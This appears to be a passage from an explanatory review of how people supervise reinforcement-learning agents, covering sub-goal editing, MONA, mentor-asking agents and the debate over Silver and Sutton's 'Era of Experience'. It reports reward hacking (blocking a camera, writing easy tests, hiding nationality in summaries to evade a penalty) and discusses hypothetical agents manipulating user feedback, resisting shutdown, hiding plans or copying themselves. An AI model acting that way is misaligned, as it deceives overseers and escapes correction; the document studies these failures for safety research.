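DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest case of an agent becoming harder to understand after people stopped showing it how to reason. Sullivan and Koller's experiments also suggest that agents are harder to understand when they learn without human demonstrations. But people could read the sub-goals of Demin and Ponomaryov's agent, which also had no demonstrations, and McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in a program trained without any human games.

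Human examples do not guarantee faithful reasoning. In 2023, before current reasoning models existed, Turpin and colleagues found that language models gave explanations that omitted real influences on their answers. Young also cites a comparison by Feng and colleagues in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but the study used only one kind of hint. Reinforcement learning may make a model's written reasoning stranger but more likely to include what influenced its answer.

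People can therefore still understand an agent trained without an expert if something else keeps its goals in terms they know. In Demin and Ponomaryov's grid world, the named sensors did this. In chess, some human concepts are probably useful to any strong player. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no comparable constraint on its reasoning, so DeepSeek brought back examples in a human style for the next model. These were mainly meant to show it how to set out its reasoning, since R1-Zero had already learned to solve the problems without them.

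## How people can supervise goals they did not choose

Even when people can read a goal an agent has found, somebody has to decide whether the agent should pursue it. Suppose the parcel robot plans to wedge a chair against the door. A person could delete that step from the plan, encourage the robot to practise something else, withhold approval when the robot moves the chair, or wait for the robot to ask what to do. Researchers have worked on all four approaches, which differ in how much effort they require from people and in how they fail.

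### Editing the agent's sub-goals

In the simplest arrangement, the agent proposes sub-goals and a person ranks or edits them. Two early experiments reversed these roles, so that people proposed sub-goals and an algorithm chose among them. *Human-AI Collaborative Sub-Goal Optimization in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Vo and Leong, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that has to cook dinner, where people have also suggested sub-goals that only distract it, such as turning off the television and going to the bedroom. The paper's algorithm learns during training which suggestions to keep.

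A later version, HUBS-GO, also takes account of how the suggestions are related (Ma, Vo and Leong, 2024, *Mixed-Initiative Bayesian Sub-Goal Optimization in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*). In one test, an agent has to open either a yellow door with a yellow key or a blue door with a blue key. A key goes with its own door, but collecting both keys wastes time. If wᵢ is 1 when the algorithm keeps suggestion i and 0 when it does not, the probability of each selection is

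$$q(\mathbf{w}) \propto \prod_{(u,v)} e^{\phi(w_u, w_v)} \prod_j e^{\psi(w_j)},$$

where ψ scores each suggestion by itself and φ scores a related pair. Suppose φ is 1 for keeping a key and its own door, −2 for keeping both keys and −2 for keeping both doors, and all other scores are 0. The yellow pair alone scores 1 and all four suggestions together score −2, so the yellow pair is e³, or about 20, times as likely. Training adjusts the scores to favour selections that help the agent predict its future reward accurately.

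Ma and colleagues imitated mistaken advice by adding sub-goals in the corners of rooms, away from the route. They compared HUBS-GO with h-DQN, which uses the same suggestions without filtering them, and HIRO, which finds its own sub-goals. The scores are average returns during training, and completing the task earns 1 point.

| Agent | Four rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|
| HUBS-GO, sensible advice | 0.89 | 0.88 |
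| HUBS-GO, misleading advice added | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| h-DQN, sensible advice | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| h-DQN, misleading advice added | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| HIRO, no advice | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The filter clearly reduced the harm from misleading sub-goals, and HUBS-GO learned quickly once it had got past them. But on average it did worse with misleading advice than HIRO did with no advice. Ma and colleagues also assume that the suggestions include a workable route to the goal, and they acknowledge that the method still relies heavily on human effort.

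The algorithm can tell good advice from bad only by its effect on the main reward. Suppose a person tells the parcel robot to wait at the door until a child has gone past. Waiting delays the delivery, and the reward function doesn't account for the child's safety, so a filter would tend to drop this sub-goal along with the pointless trips to the corner. The advice can reliably protect the child only if the robot isn't free to discard it, but then the robot must also follow the person's mistaken advice.

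In other systems, people respond to what the agent does. *MENTOR* (2024) trains a reward model on people's preferences and uses it in an agent whose high-level policy sets targets for a low-level one. When a language model writes the plan, people can edit it directly. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) lets users comment on a plan in words or add, change and remove steps themselves. It also surveys users on how much mental effort each method took and whether the plan changed as they intended.

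*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using a language-model assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users could intervene at each stage. Intervening helped people repair flawed plans and correct errors during execution. It did not help them judge when to trust the result, probably because the assistant's wrong plans often looked plausible. It also took a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and made some plans worse.

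Supervision takes more work as the number of sub-goals grows. Bagaria and colleagues trained an agent that found about 200 options in a single video game. A person who spent one minute reviewing each would need more than three hours.

### Influencing what the agent practises

An agent that sets its own goals may produce too many for anyone to edit, but a person can still influence the part of the system that generates them. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that ignored people entirely when choosing what to do would be useless and perhaps dangerous, while one that needed instructions at every step would hardly be autonomous. They therefore propose agents that choose their own goals but let a teacher influence how they represent goals or how often they select each one.

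Take a generator that selects goals in proportion to learning progress, LP. A teacher could multiply each goal's learning progress by a weight, w:

$$P(g) \propto w(g)\,LP(g).$$

If the parcel robot's learning progress is 0.25 at closing doors and 0.05 at handling fragile parcels, it spends a sixth of its practice on fragile parcels when the teacher weights the two goals equally. If the teacher weights handling fragile parcels ten times as heavily as closing doors, that share rises to two thirds. The teacher doesn't have to write a reward or show the robot how to hold anything. But if the robot is making no progress with fragile parcels, it won't practise with them whatever the weight, so the teacher has to find an easier exercise first.

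Good teachers supervise children who pursue goals of their own. Sigaud and colleagues draw on education research that distinguishes direct instruction, free play and guided play. In guided play, an adult makes a child's own discoveries more fruitful by getting the child interested in a task, keeping them from drifting away or giving up, and helping only with what they can't yet manage alone. Education researchers believe guided play works best, but in 2021 it had no counterpart in AI.

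The teacher therefore has to continually track what the learner can do. The agent also needs social abilities that few systems have. Sigaud and colleagues checked existing agents against a list of these abilities. The agent with most of them, GANGSTR combined with a teaching method called HME, could form a model of its tutor and absorb the tutor's guidance, but it could not recognise signals that somebody was teaching it or learn by watching others. The paper is a research plan, so it does not test whether teaching would keep an agent's goals acceptable.

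A teachable agent may also learn to follow its teacher instead of learning the task. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that seemed to learn from an expert bot how to visit spheres in the right order. When the bot disappeared partway through a training attempt, the agent remembered the order and carried on correctly. But when a bot visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it.

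### Approving each step

Reinforcement learning makes a step more likely if high rewards follow it later, even if those rewards come from a trick that nobody has noticed. Editing and teaching don't change this. Google DeepMind's method MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes the link between a step and later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent tricks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

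Training works as follows. The agent takes a step, and an overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens later. The agent receives the estimate as an approval reward, r^A, on top of any immediate reward, r^I. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA then try to maximise different quantities:

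$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t.$$

A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but its training favours those whose steps the overseer expects to be useful.

#### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a small grid world in which the agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points at each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box, so the agent should be rewarded for only one box. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push in two boxes and score twice. Suppose the intended route takes 8 steps and the trick takes 25. Without discounting, the returns are 0.92 and 1.75, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trick.

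Farquhar and colleagues set the approval to the value that the next state would have for an agent that behaves as intended. A push towards the hole leaves 7 steps to go, so it earns an approval of 0.93 and a total of 0.92. A push towards the camera might leave 9 steps, for an approval of 0.91 and a total of 0.90. The MONA agent therefore pushes towards the hole. The calculation doesn't include the 1.75 points, so the overseer doesn't need to know that the trick exists.

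In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the published results for agents with neural networks. The ordinary agent used the trick in 91.5% of attempts, while the MONA agent never used it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

#### Easy tests and hidden nationality

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google language model. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not how thorough they were. If the problem is to determine whether a triangle has two equal sides, all ten tests could have the answer "true", and a program that always answers "true" would pass. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests like these. Its programs did well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model scored lower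 on its own tests and higher on the separate ones.

In the other experiment, the model had to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model first summarised the application, with a penalty for any mention of nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. With ordinary training it scored almost perfectly and was rarely penalised, because it had learned to hide the nationality in the summary's wording.

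In one example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher had identical details, including $355 a year left after expenses. The model's summary presented the Welsh applicant's finances favourably but described the English applicant's small surplus as needing careful consideration. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without using nationality, and the switch made no difference to its score.

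In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid nationality. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention it before this training. An agent can therefore learn to conceal its reasoning even if nobody penalises it for being open.

#### What the overseer may look at

The protection depends on keeping later results out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The summaries again carried hidden signals of the applicant's nationality, because the agent learned to write them in a tone that swayed the fixed copy.

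Forecasts can cause the same problem if the forecaster understands more than the overseer. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market, where people bet on results, to forecast how well a summary will score. The traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve a trick without understanding it.

An automated overseer's feedback can also be too poor to teach the agent anything. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether a step led to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it led to the trick, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval signal. In the best run the agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails at everything has little chance to cheat. Training also lasted only 1,536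 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once.

#### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals the return an expert could get afterwards, the agent does at least as well as that expert from every state. But it will usually get less reward than an ordinary agent, because it has no incentive to adopt a strategy whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think it is usually enough to monitor for mistakes and correct them. They developed it for future systems whose mistakes people may be unable to detect.

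Designers can recover some performance by counting real rewards from the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, this helped when the approval was noisy, but counting too many steps led the agent to use the trick again. The trade-off also doesn't always change smoothly with the number of steps. The paper constructs a task in which considering two steps instead of one lowers the agent's return from 91 to −91.

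MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that checked for each known test and returned the stored answer. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that such tricks are easier to detect and usually less dangerous, though they don't guarantee this. A harmful plan could happen to look best at every step, or an agent that had acquired its own goal could take a step that commits it to pursuing that goal later.

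### Asking for help

MONA needs approval for every step in training. An agent that asked for help only in unfamiliar situations would take up less of a person's time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin. The researchers moved the coin and let the agent ask what to do. A second agent, trained with the coin in varied places, stood in for the human mentor and chose the next action whenever the first agent asked.

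In one version, the agent asked for help when it was less sure of its action than it had usually been in training. Across 1,000 levels, this improved its results even when it rarely asked. But it seldom asked when it passed the coin. It mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, where there was no longer a coin, and by then it had already made the mistake the help was supposed to prevent.

Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual images or unusual activity in the agent's network. This worked better than asking when the agent was unsure, but only about as well as asking at random moments. They suspect random questions helped because many came early in the level.

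Trinh and colleagues tested how much better an agent could do by training two programs, on the test levels themselves, to decide when to ask for help. The program that saw the screen asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which saw only the first agent's internal representation of the screen, asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the first agent's network did not represent the coin at all. This fits Langosco and colleagues' earlier finding that a visible coin made no difference to such an agent's value estimates. An agent like this cannot use its own uncertainty to detect that the coin has moved.

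Trinh and colleagues measured the demand on the mentor as the share of steps at which the agent asked for help. They did not subtract this from the reward because the value of a mentor's time varies so much between applications. If the parcel robot delivers 100 parcels a day in 20 steps each and asks at 10% of steps, it asks 200 questions a day. At 30 seconds per answer, answering them takes 100 minutes a day for one robot.

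The theoretical paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) looks for agents that need less help over time. An agent may keep asking questions, but the total must grow more slowly than the number of steps. If it grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, so the rate would fall from 1% of steps to 0.1%.

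This requires the mentor's answer in one situation to be nearly as good in similar ones. The robot can then apply what it learned about one stiff door to another. The condition can be hard to meet in CoinRun, where a coin that occupies only a few pixels can change which move is right.

### Judging a step before its effects appear

All these arrangements rely on a person, or a program standing in for one, to recognise a good step before it has had its effect. AlphaGo's move 37 shows that even experts can fail to do this. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and understood its purpose only after the game. An editor would probably have deleted it, and a teacher would have encouraged more conventional play. A mentor would have recommended another move, although a confident agent would not have asked for advice. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA agent would find such a move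 difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

An agent could explain the purpose of a strange step before the overseer judges it. MONA allows this, and it might keep the overseer from rejecting some good ideas. But it also gives the agent a reason to write persuasive explanations, whether or not they are true, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step tricks more likely.

The easy programming tests show the opposite case, in which a harmful step looks ordinary. Each test is correct, and "write ten tests, then write the program" is a sensible plan. An editor who checked only the plan would approve it, and the agent would have no reason to ask for help because the situation is familiar.

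MONA works better here because the overseer only has to avoid rating the harmful step above the good one, and can do that without recognising which step is harmful. In the experiment, the overseer deliberately ignored how thorough the tests were, yet the MONA model did not learn to make them easy, because easier tests brought it no later reward.

Even this condition can fail. The overseer gave each test 1 point if it was both valid and correct, and 0.3 if it was only one of the two. Ten easy, correct tests average 1 point, while ten harder tests with one wrong answer average 0.93. An agent that often made mistakes on hard tests would therefore have a reason to write easy ones, even under MONA.

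Overseers would find a step easier to judge if they waited to see what it does. One recommendation in the discussion below the post by Farquhar and colleagues is that, when an agent operates a computer, the overseer should see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. But the longer the overseer waits, the more the approval depends on results, until MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and that it can't do unacceptable harm. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be a severe restriction for agents far more capable than people, and they do not know how small the steps would have to be.

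## The argument that agents learning from experience need less supervision

MONA's overseer judges each step before its effects appear. The opposite approach is to measure what happens after the agent acts and use the measurement as the reward. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents trained this way will surpass people in many fields. Silver was the lead researcher on AlphaGo, and Sutton designed OaK, the planned agent that would find its own sub-problems.

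The agents they have in mind would keep learning for months or years instead of handling one request at a time. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and exercise through a wearable device, and a science agent could run experiments to find a new material. The case that such agents could manage with little human judgement has four premises:

1. If people judge an agent's actions in advance, the agent cannot discover anything that its judges fail to appreciate.
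2. The world supplies measurable signals, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, that can serve as rewards without this limit.
3. A small amount of feedback from users is enough to select the right signals and adjust them.
4. Somebody will notice mistakes in the reward in time to correct them.

Silver and Sutton do not conclude that people can stop supervising. They acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They mainly promise less human work during training. Whether this also means less oversight depends on the last two premises, which have the least evidence.

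### Rewards on two levels

Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it comes from the consequences of an action rather than an expert's opinion of the action. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. An expert's rating based only on reading the recipe would not be grounded.

Suppose a user asks a health assistant to "improve my fitness". The reward function, which in this proposal is a neural network, takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and puts out a single number. For this request, it might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. A very simple version is a weighted sum:

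$$r_{\mathbf{w}} = w_1 x_{\text{steps}} + w_2 x_{\text{sleep}} + w_3 x_{\text{heart}}.$$

Each x measures how much that signal has improved, with 1 as the maximum, and the weights w determine how much each signal counts. On the lower level, the agent learns the policy that earns the most reward under the current weights. On the upper level, a second process adjusts the weights to increase F, the user's satisfaction with the result:

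$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{\mathbf{w},t}\Bigr], \qquad \mathbf{w}^{*} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} F(\pi_{\mathbf{w}}).$$

Suppose the weights for steps, sleep and heart rate start at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the agent can recommend one of two plans:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs late in the evening | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
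| Short walks in the morning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The agent recommends the evening runs. After a week, the user reports feeling exhausted, and the upper level changes the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The morning walks now score higher, so the agent recommends them instead. The user did not have to design a plan or even work out that sleep was the problem.

The scheme needs little human data because most of the learning happens at the lower level. A device that takes a reading every minute supplies 10,080 readings of each signal for every weekly rating a user gives.

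### The ceiling on human judgement

Go provides good evidence that human judgement can hold an agent back. AlphaGo Zero overtook a network trained on human games, and training that required experts to approve each move would have discouraged AlphaGo's move 37.

Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with the checking program. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

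AlphaProof also shows the limits of the premise. It started from human examples but could go beyond them because a checking program, rather than a mathematician's opinion, determined whether each new proof was right. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from ordinary text. Using human opinion as the reward puts a ceiling on what an agent can achieve, but starting from human examples does not necessarily do so, although the paper sometimes treats the two as the same problem.

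A more serious problem is that the ceiling also blocks harmful strategies. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that Silver's former colleagues designed MONA to prevent effective long-term strategies that people don't understand, which are exactly what Silver and Sutton hope for. Byrnes works full time on how to give reinforcement learning agents acceptable goals. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable agents will probably need long-term goals, and he considers MONA too restrictive, but he regards this as bad news.

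Rewarding only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, could avoid some of the danger. An agent trained this way has less reason to take drastic steps towards a distant goal. But as Byrnes notes, it would also lose the long-term planning that was one of the proposal's main attractions.

The premise is therefore well supported, at least for tasks where a reliable check can replace the human judge. But a judge who rejects every unfamiliar strategy blocks both AlphaGo's move 37 and the blocked-camera trick. Without the judge, the agent can learn either, and only the reward determines which.

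### Signals that the world supplies

Silver and Sutton list many measurable quantities, including cost, error rates, profit, exam results and energy consumption. They also cite an argument, which they both helped develop, that a single signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because achieving even a simple goal in a complicated world can take many skills.

The successes they cite are narrower. Reinforcement learning programs mastered backgammon, chess, poker and StarCraft. By their account, though, these programs did not move from simulated problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. They expect that agents that act in the real world and choose among many signals will now do so.

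A commenter on Byrnes's essay urges caution about the earlier record because programs such as AlphaZero worked in settings where specification gaming was hardly possible. In Go, winning is both the reward signal and the goal, but a step count used as a reward signal is only loosely related to fitness.

Byrnes uses the proposal's own examples to show how an agent might exploit the difference. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could earn more by getting someone to attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward counts hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. An agent with enough power could force the user to exercise without end and prevent anyone from switching it off. If the goal is for the user to learn Spanish over five years, the agent could start by getting money, stealing it if necessary, because money would help with almost any method, including bribing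 the examiner.

These cases require different levels of ability. The paint shaker case needs only a cooperative user or a robot arm, and it closely resembles the loops that agents have already found in boat races. The forced exercise case needs an agent that can overpower people and resist shutdown. Evidence that agents game rewards directly supports the paint shaker case, but it doesn't show that a health assistant would ever be able to force people to exercise.

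Even an accurate measurement can reflect somebody's judgement. A Spanish exam measures what its writers decided to test, weighted as they chose. If it has no speaking component, an agent that drills users on written grammar can raise their marks while they still struggle to order a meal. The agent therefore depends heavily on the experts who wrote the exam, even though no expert rates its lessons.

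Silver and Sutton are right that measurable signals can let an agent learn without human judges where a computer can check the entire result. For fitness, education or climate, they assert but do not show that the available signals are close enough to the intended goal. They partly accept that the signals may fall short, which is why their proposal has an upper level.

### Whether feedback can repair the reward

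The upper level is meant to catch bad signals. If the user's step count rises while the user becomes less happy, it can give steps less weight. In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver applied the idea to the thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paperclips. He said a system whose overall goal was human well-being would detect people's distress once it made too many paperclips, and would then optimise a different combination of signals. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

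Byrnes objects that choosing among reward functions doesn't help if all of them are bad. He imagines an upper level that sets the weights of a hundred signals, and compares the possible settings to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions.

The fitness example shows how this can happen with only three signals. Suppose the weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the agent can fake any one signal up to its maximum of 1 without changing the others. At least one weight must be a third or more, so faking that signal earns at least 0.33. The morning walks earn

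$$0.2\,w_1 + 0.2\,w_2 + 0.1\,w_3 \le 0.2.$$

No choice of weights makes the honest plan the best one. If the user complains about the paint shaker, the upper level can reduce the weight on steps, but then the agent has more reason to fake one of the other signals.

Instead of using a weighted sum, a neural network could take in the whole situation, including the paint shaker, and learn that steps recorded there do not count. Byrnes replies that a learned reward changes the form of specification gaming without removing it, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to write down the reward function in enough detail for others to look for loopholes. Silver and Sutton only sketch one possible approach, without that detail or an experiment to test it. Byrnes's prediction that every version will have a dangerous loophole is also untested.

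#### Gaming the feedback

The agent might also influence the user's ratings. In the example, it receives a reward of 0.26 a week from the evening runs until the user complains, and 0.18 from the morning walks afterwards, so an honest complaint lowers its reward by 0.08 a week. An agent that plans only as far as the next rating has no incentive to prevent this, but one that plans for years could gain by persuading the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress.

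Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that one can also treat human feedback as the agent's overall reward and the other signals as an intrinsic reward that helps the agent obtain it. This would remove the conflict between the two levels, because a useful complaint would help the agent earn better ratings later. But the agent would then benefit from anything that produces good ratings. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent could force people to give positive feedback or alter them so that they show fewer signs of distress.

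Honest ratings can also mislead. A user may be satisfied because the plan looks promising, even if it hasn't worked. The health assistant might then confuse means with ends, as in Marklund and colleagues' work, and learn to keep offering promising plans that never get its user fit.

#### When the value function lags behind

Correcting the reward function does not immediately correct the agent. Byrnes points out that an agent of this type generally evaluates its plans with its value function. Training brings the value function closer to the real reward, but only for things the agent has experienced. In other situations the two can differ, which can lead to goal misgeneralisation.

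A common form of the update, with a learning rate α, is

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(\text{observed return} - V).$$

If α is 0.1 and the agent's estimate for a plan is 1 point too high, the error falls to 0.9 after one attempt and to about 0.35 after ten. This delay does little harm when the plan involves evening runs. But if the agent plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function, the first attempt may do serious harm before the agent can correct its estimate.

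Byrnes's clearest example of such a difference is that many people avoid highly addictive drugs, which would be very rewarding, because they expect to regret taking them. Some people with an addiction take medicines that make alcohol unpleasant or block the effect of opioids. In his terms, both groups follow their value function over their reward function, and those who take the medicines also change their reward function. This is admirable in a person, but a designer who relies on the reward function to control an agent would not want the agent to do the same.

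The comparison assumes that the brain works like a reinforcement learning agent, which is Byrnes's view and not an established fact. The underlying point does not depend on this assumption, since Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had a correct reward and still valued the wall instead of the coin. Present evidence shows that a little feedback can change what an agent does, but it does not establish the premise that feedback will reliably correct a bad reward.

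### Train, observe and fix

Silver and Sutton argue that learning from experience can make an agent safer in some respects. A fixed system may not detect that the world has changed, while an agent that keeps learning can adapt to broken equipment or a pandemic. The assistant that Shah and colleagues imagine, for example, could stop booking restaurants after a few unhappy responses.

They also argue that an agent could recognise when its behaviour worries or upsets people and change course, and that people could correct a bad reward function gradually by trial and error. They compare this with how people set goals for one another and revise those goals when somebody exploits them. They add that neither process guarantees perfect results.

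Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can still undo them. Shah and colleagues' tree-cutting agent kept learning from a correct reward, but once it had destroyed a forest that could not regrow, nothing it learned afterward could undo the damage.

Byrnes describes the cycle developers already use. They train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn the agent off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In the boat race, for instance, they might add waypoints to the reward or remove the targets the boat was circling. Byrnes considers this a good method for now.

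He expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough in the real world to treat its developers' intervention as one more obstacle. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects people to turn it off if they discover its plans could hide those plans or copy itself elsewhere first. Earlier warning signs might not help, because developers would use the same cycle to remove them and then believe they had solved the problem.

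#### How long the cycle will last

Byrnes does not think the failure is close. When a commenter brought up the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025, he replied that companies could train that behaviour away with existing methods, since lying and cheating are about as easy to penalise as wrong answers. The unapproved actions that Anthropic reported in 2026 show that related problems persisted.

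The commenter agreed about the near future but offered a hopeful reason to worry less about the distant future. Suppose a company sets a million AI researchers to work on improving AI, and their rewards lead them to produce papers that look good but are wrong. Progress would stop until somebody found a lasting solution to specification gaming. So companies would have to solve much of the safety problem before they could build extremely capable agents.

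Byrnes thinks they could avoid this with a simple reward button. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, the owner waits until the money is in the bank, checks how the agent earned it, and only then presses the button. This requires an agent that can learn from rare, late rewards, which he expects future agents to do. The owner would have a very profitable agent that still cared only about the button, and the arrangement would last until the agent could seize the button.

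The two also disagree about whether people could use such agents to do safety research. The commenter argues that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Byrnes answers that the agent would earn its reward by convincing people, and that people working on AI safety have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct. If checking is easy, people can inspect the results to supervise an agent more capable than they are, but flawed results may look fine if checking is hard.

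Another commenter thinks the outcome depends on when the patches stop working. If they fail early, companies have to invest in safety, and if they fail late, AI may already have helped with the safety research. The dangerous case is in between, when agents can speed up AI development but can't yet be trusted with research on how to control it. In a further reply, a commenter doubts that companies would respond well even to an early failure, given how often they have released systems with predictable flaws.

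Rohin Shah, who heads safety work on general AI at Google DeepMind and helped to develop MONA, is less pessimistic than Byrnes. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he calls catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He and Wiblin also discuss why success in aligning current systems is not strong evidence about superhuman ones. The train-and-fix cycle has a good record with agents that cannot resist it, but neither side can yet test it on agents that could resist.

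#### The pace of the physical world

Silver and Sutton's last safety argument is that experience takes time. Even if AI designs a drug in minutes, people still have to test it in trials, which take much longer. The need for such trials may naturally limit how quickly AI can improve itself.

This limit applies only where the agent has to wait for results from the real world. It did not slow AlphaGo Zero or AlphaProof, because a computer could run the games and check the proofs. Some rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest, such as the strength of a new material in a simulator, would also not require a physical trial. An agent might need very few physical trials to improve its own software.

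Slow consequences also delay the discovery of mistakes. If a drug causes harm only after five years, even careful monitoring of its effects cannot reveal the harm sooner.

Asking the user for little feedback makes this worse. Suppose the health assistant's user gives one rating a week and has a one-in-four chance of noticing a particular fault each time. The user will need four ratings on average to notice it, and by then an agent that acts every minute will have acted about 40,000 times. With daily ratings and the same odds, the number falls to about 5,800, but the user has to give seven times as many ratings. A designer can reduce both the user's work and the expected delay only by making each rating more likely to reveal the fault.

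The premise that people will correct errors in time is well supported for visible, reversible mistakes by agents that can't interfere with the correction, but it is unsupported for mistakes that are hidden or permanent.

### What human data contributes besides skill

Byrnes thinks that the friendly behaviour of today's language models is some evidence that they are not secretly indifferent to people, though he adds several qualifications. He reasons that a language model starts by predicting text that people wrote, so if people usually respond kindly in some situation, the model learns to do the same.

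An agent that learns only from rewards doesn't come to value a norm by watching people follow it. If it watches a man wait in a queue for ice cream, it learns that waiting leads to ice cream, but it doesn't acquire any wish to wait its turn. Most people also value fitting in and being fair for their own sake, and Byrnes believes this comes from something in the human brain's reward system that nobody yet knows how to copy.

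Byrnes concludes that, without a new technique, apparent kindness in a powerful agent of this type would almost certainly be an act, which the agent would drop when it stopped being useful. He makes a persuasive case that a reward for steps and sleep gives an agent no reason to care about a passer-by. The case that the agent would turn on people is weaker, because it also requires that harming them would bring the agent more reward and that it could get away with it. The instrumental convergence argument depends on the same disputed conditions. Byrnes himself thinks a reward function that produces real compassion probably exists.

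Sutton has questioned this kind of worry. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether the threat is a property of AI systems that don't exist yet or something people project onto an unfamiliar "other". Byrnes replies that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself predicts future agents' capabilities from their algorithms, so it is fair to reason about their motives in the same way.

### Ineffable Intelligence

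Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the approach at Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest ever first round of venture funding, at a valuation of $5 billion. Its stated mission is to create superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

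The company's plan is more radical than the 2025 paper in one respect. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that gets no human data and discovers everything, from basic movements to new science, from the consequences of its own actions. AlphaProof, by contrast, started with human proofs. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, which co-led the investment, so they have an interest in the plan's success.

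The main evidence for this argument is AlphaGo Zero. Its proponents attribute the program's rise from an Elo rating of about 3,700 to more than 5,000 to learning purely by self-play, without human examples. But a better network design accounted for part of the gain, and the result does not show that an agent could rediscover language or physics without exact rules like those of Go.

Ineffable may also automate part of the design of its learning method. Junhyuk Oh, its head of reinforcement learning, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, according to Kahn. Kahn takes Oh's hiring as a sign that the company will use automated research to speed up its progress. People would then have less direct knowledge of both how the agent learns and what it learns.

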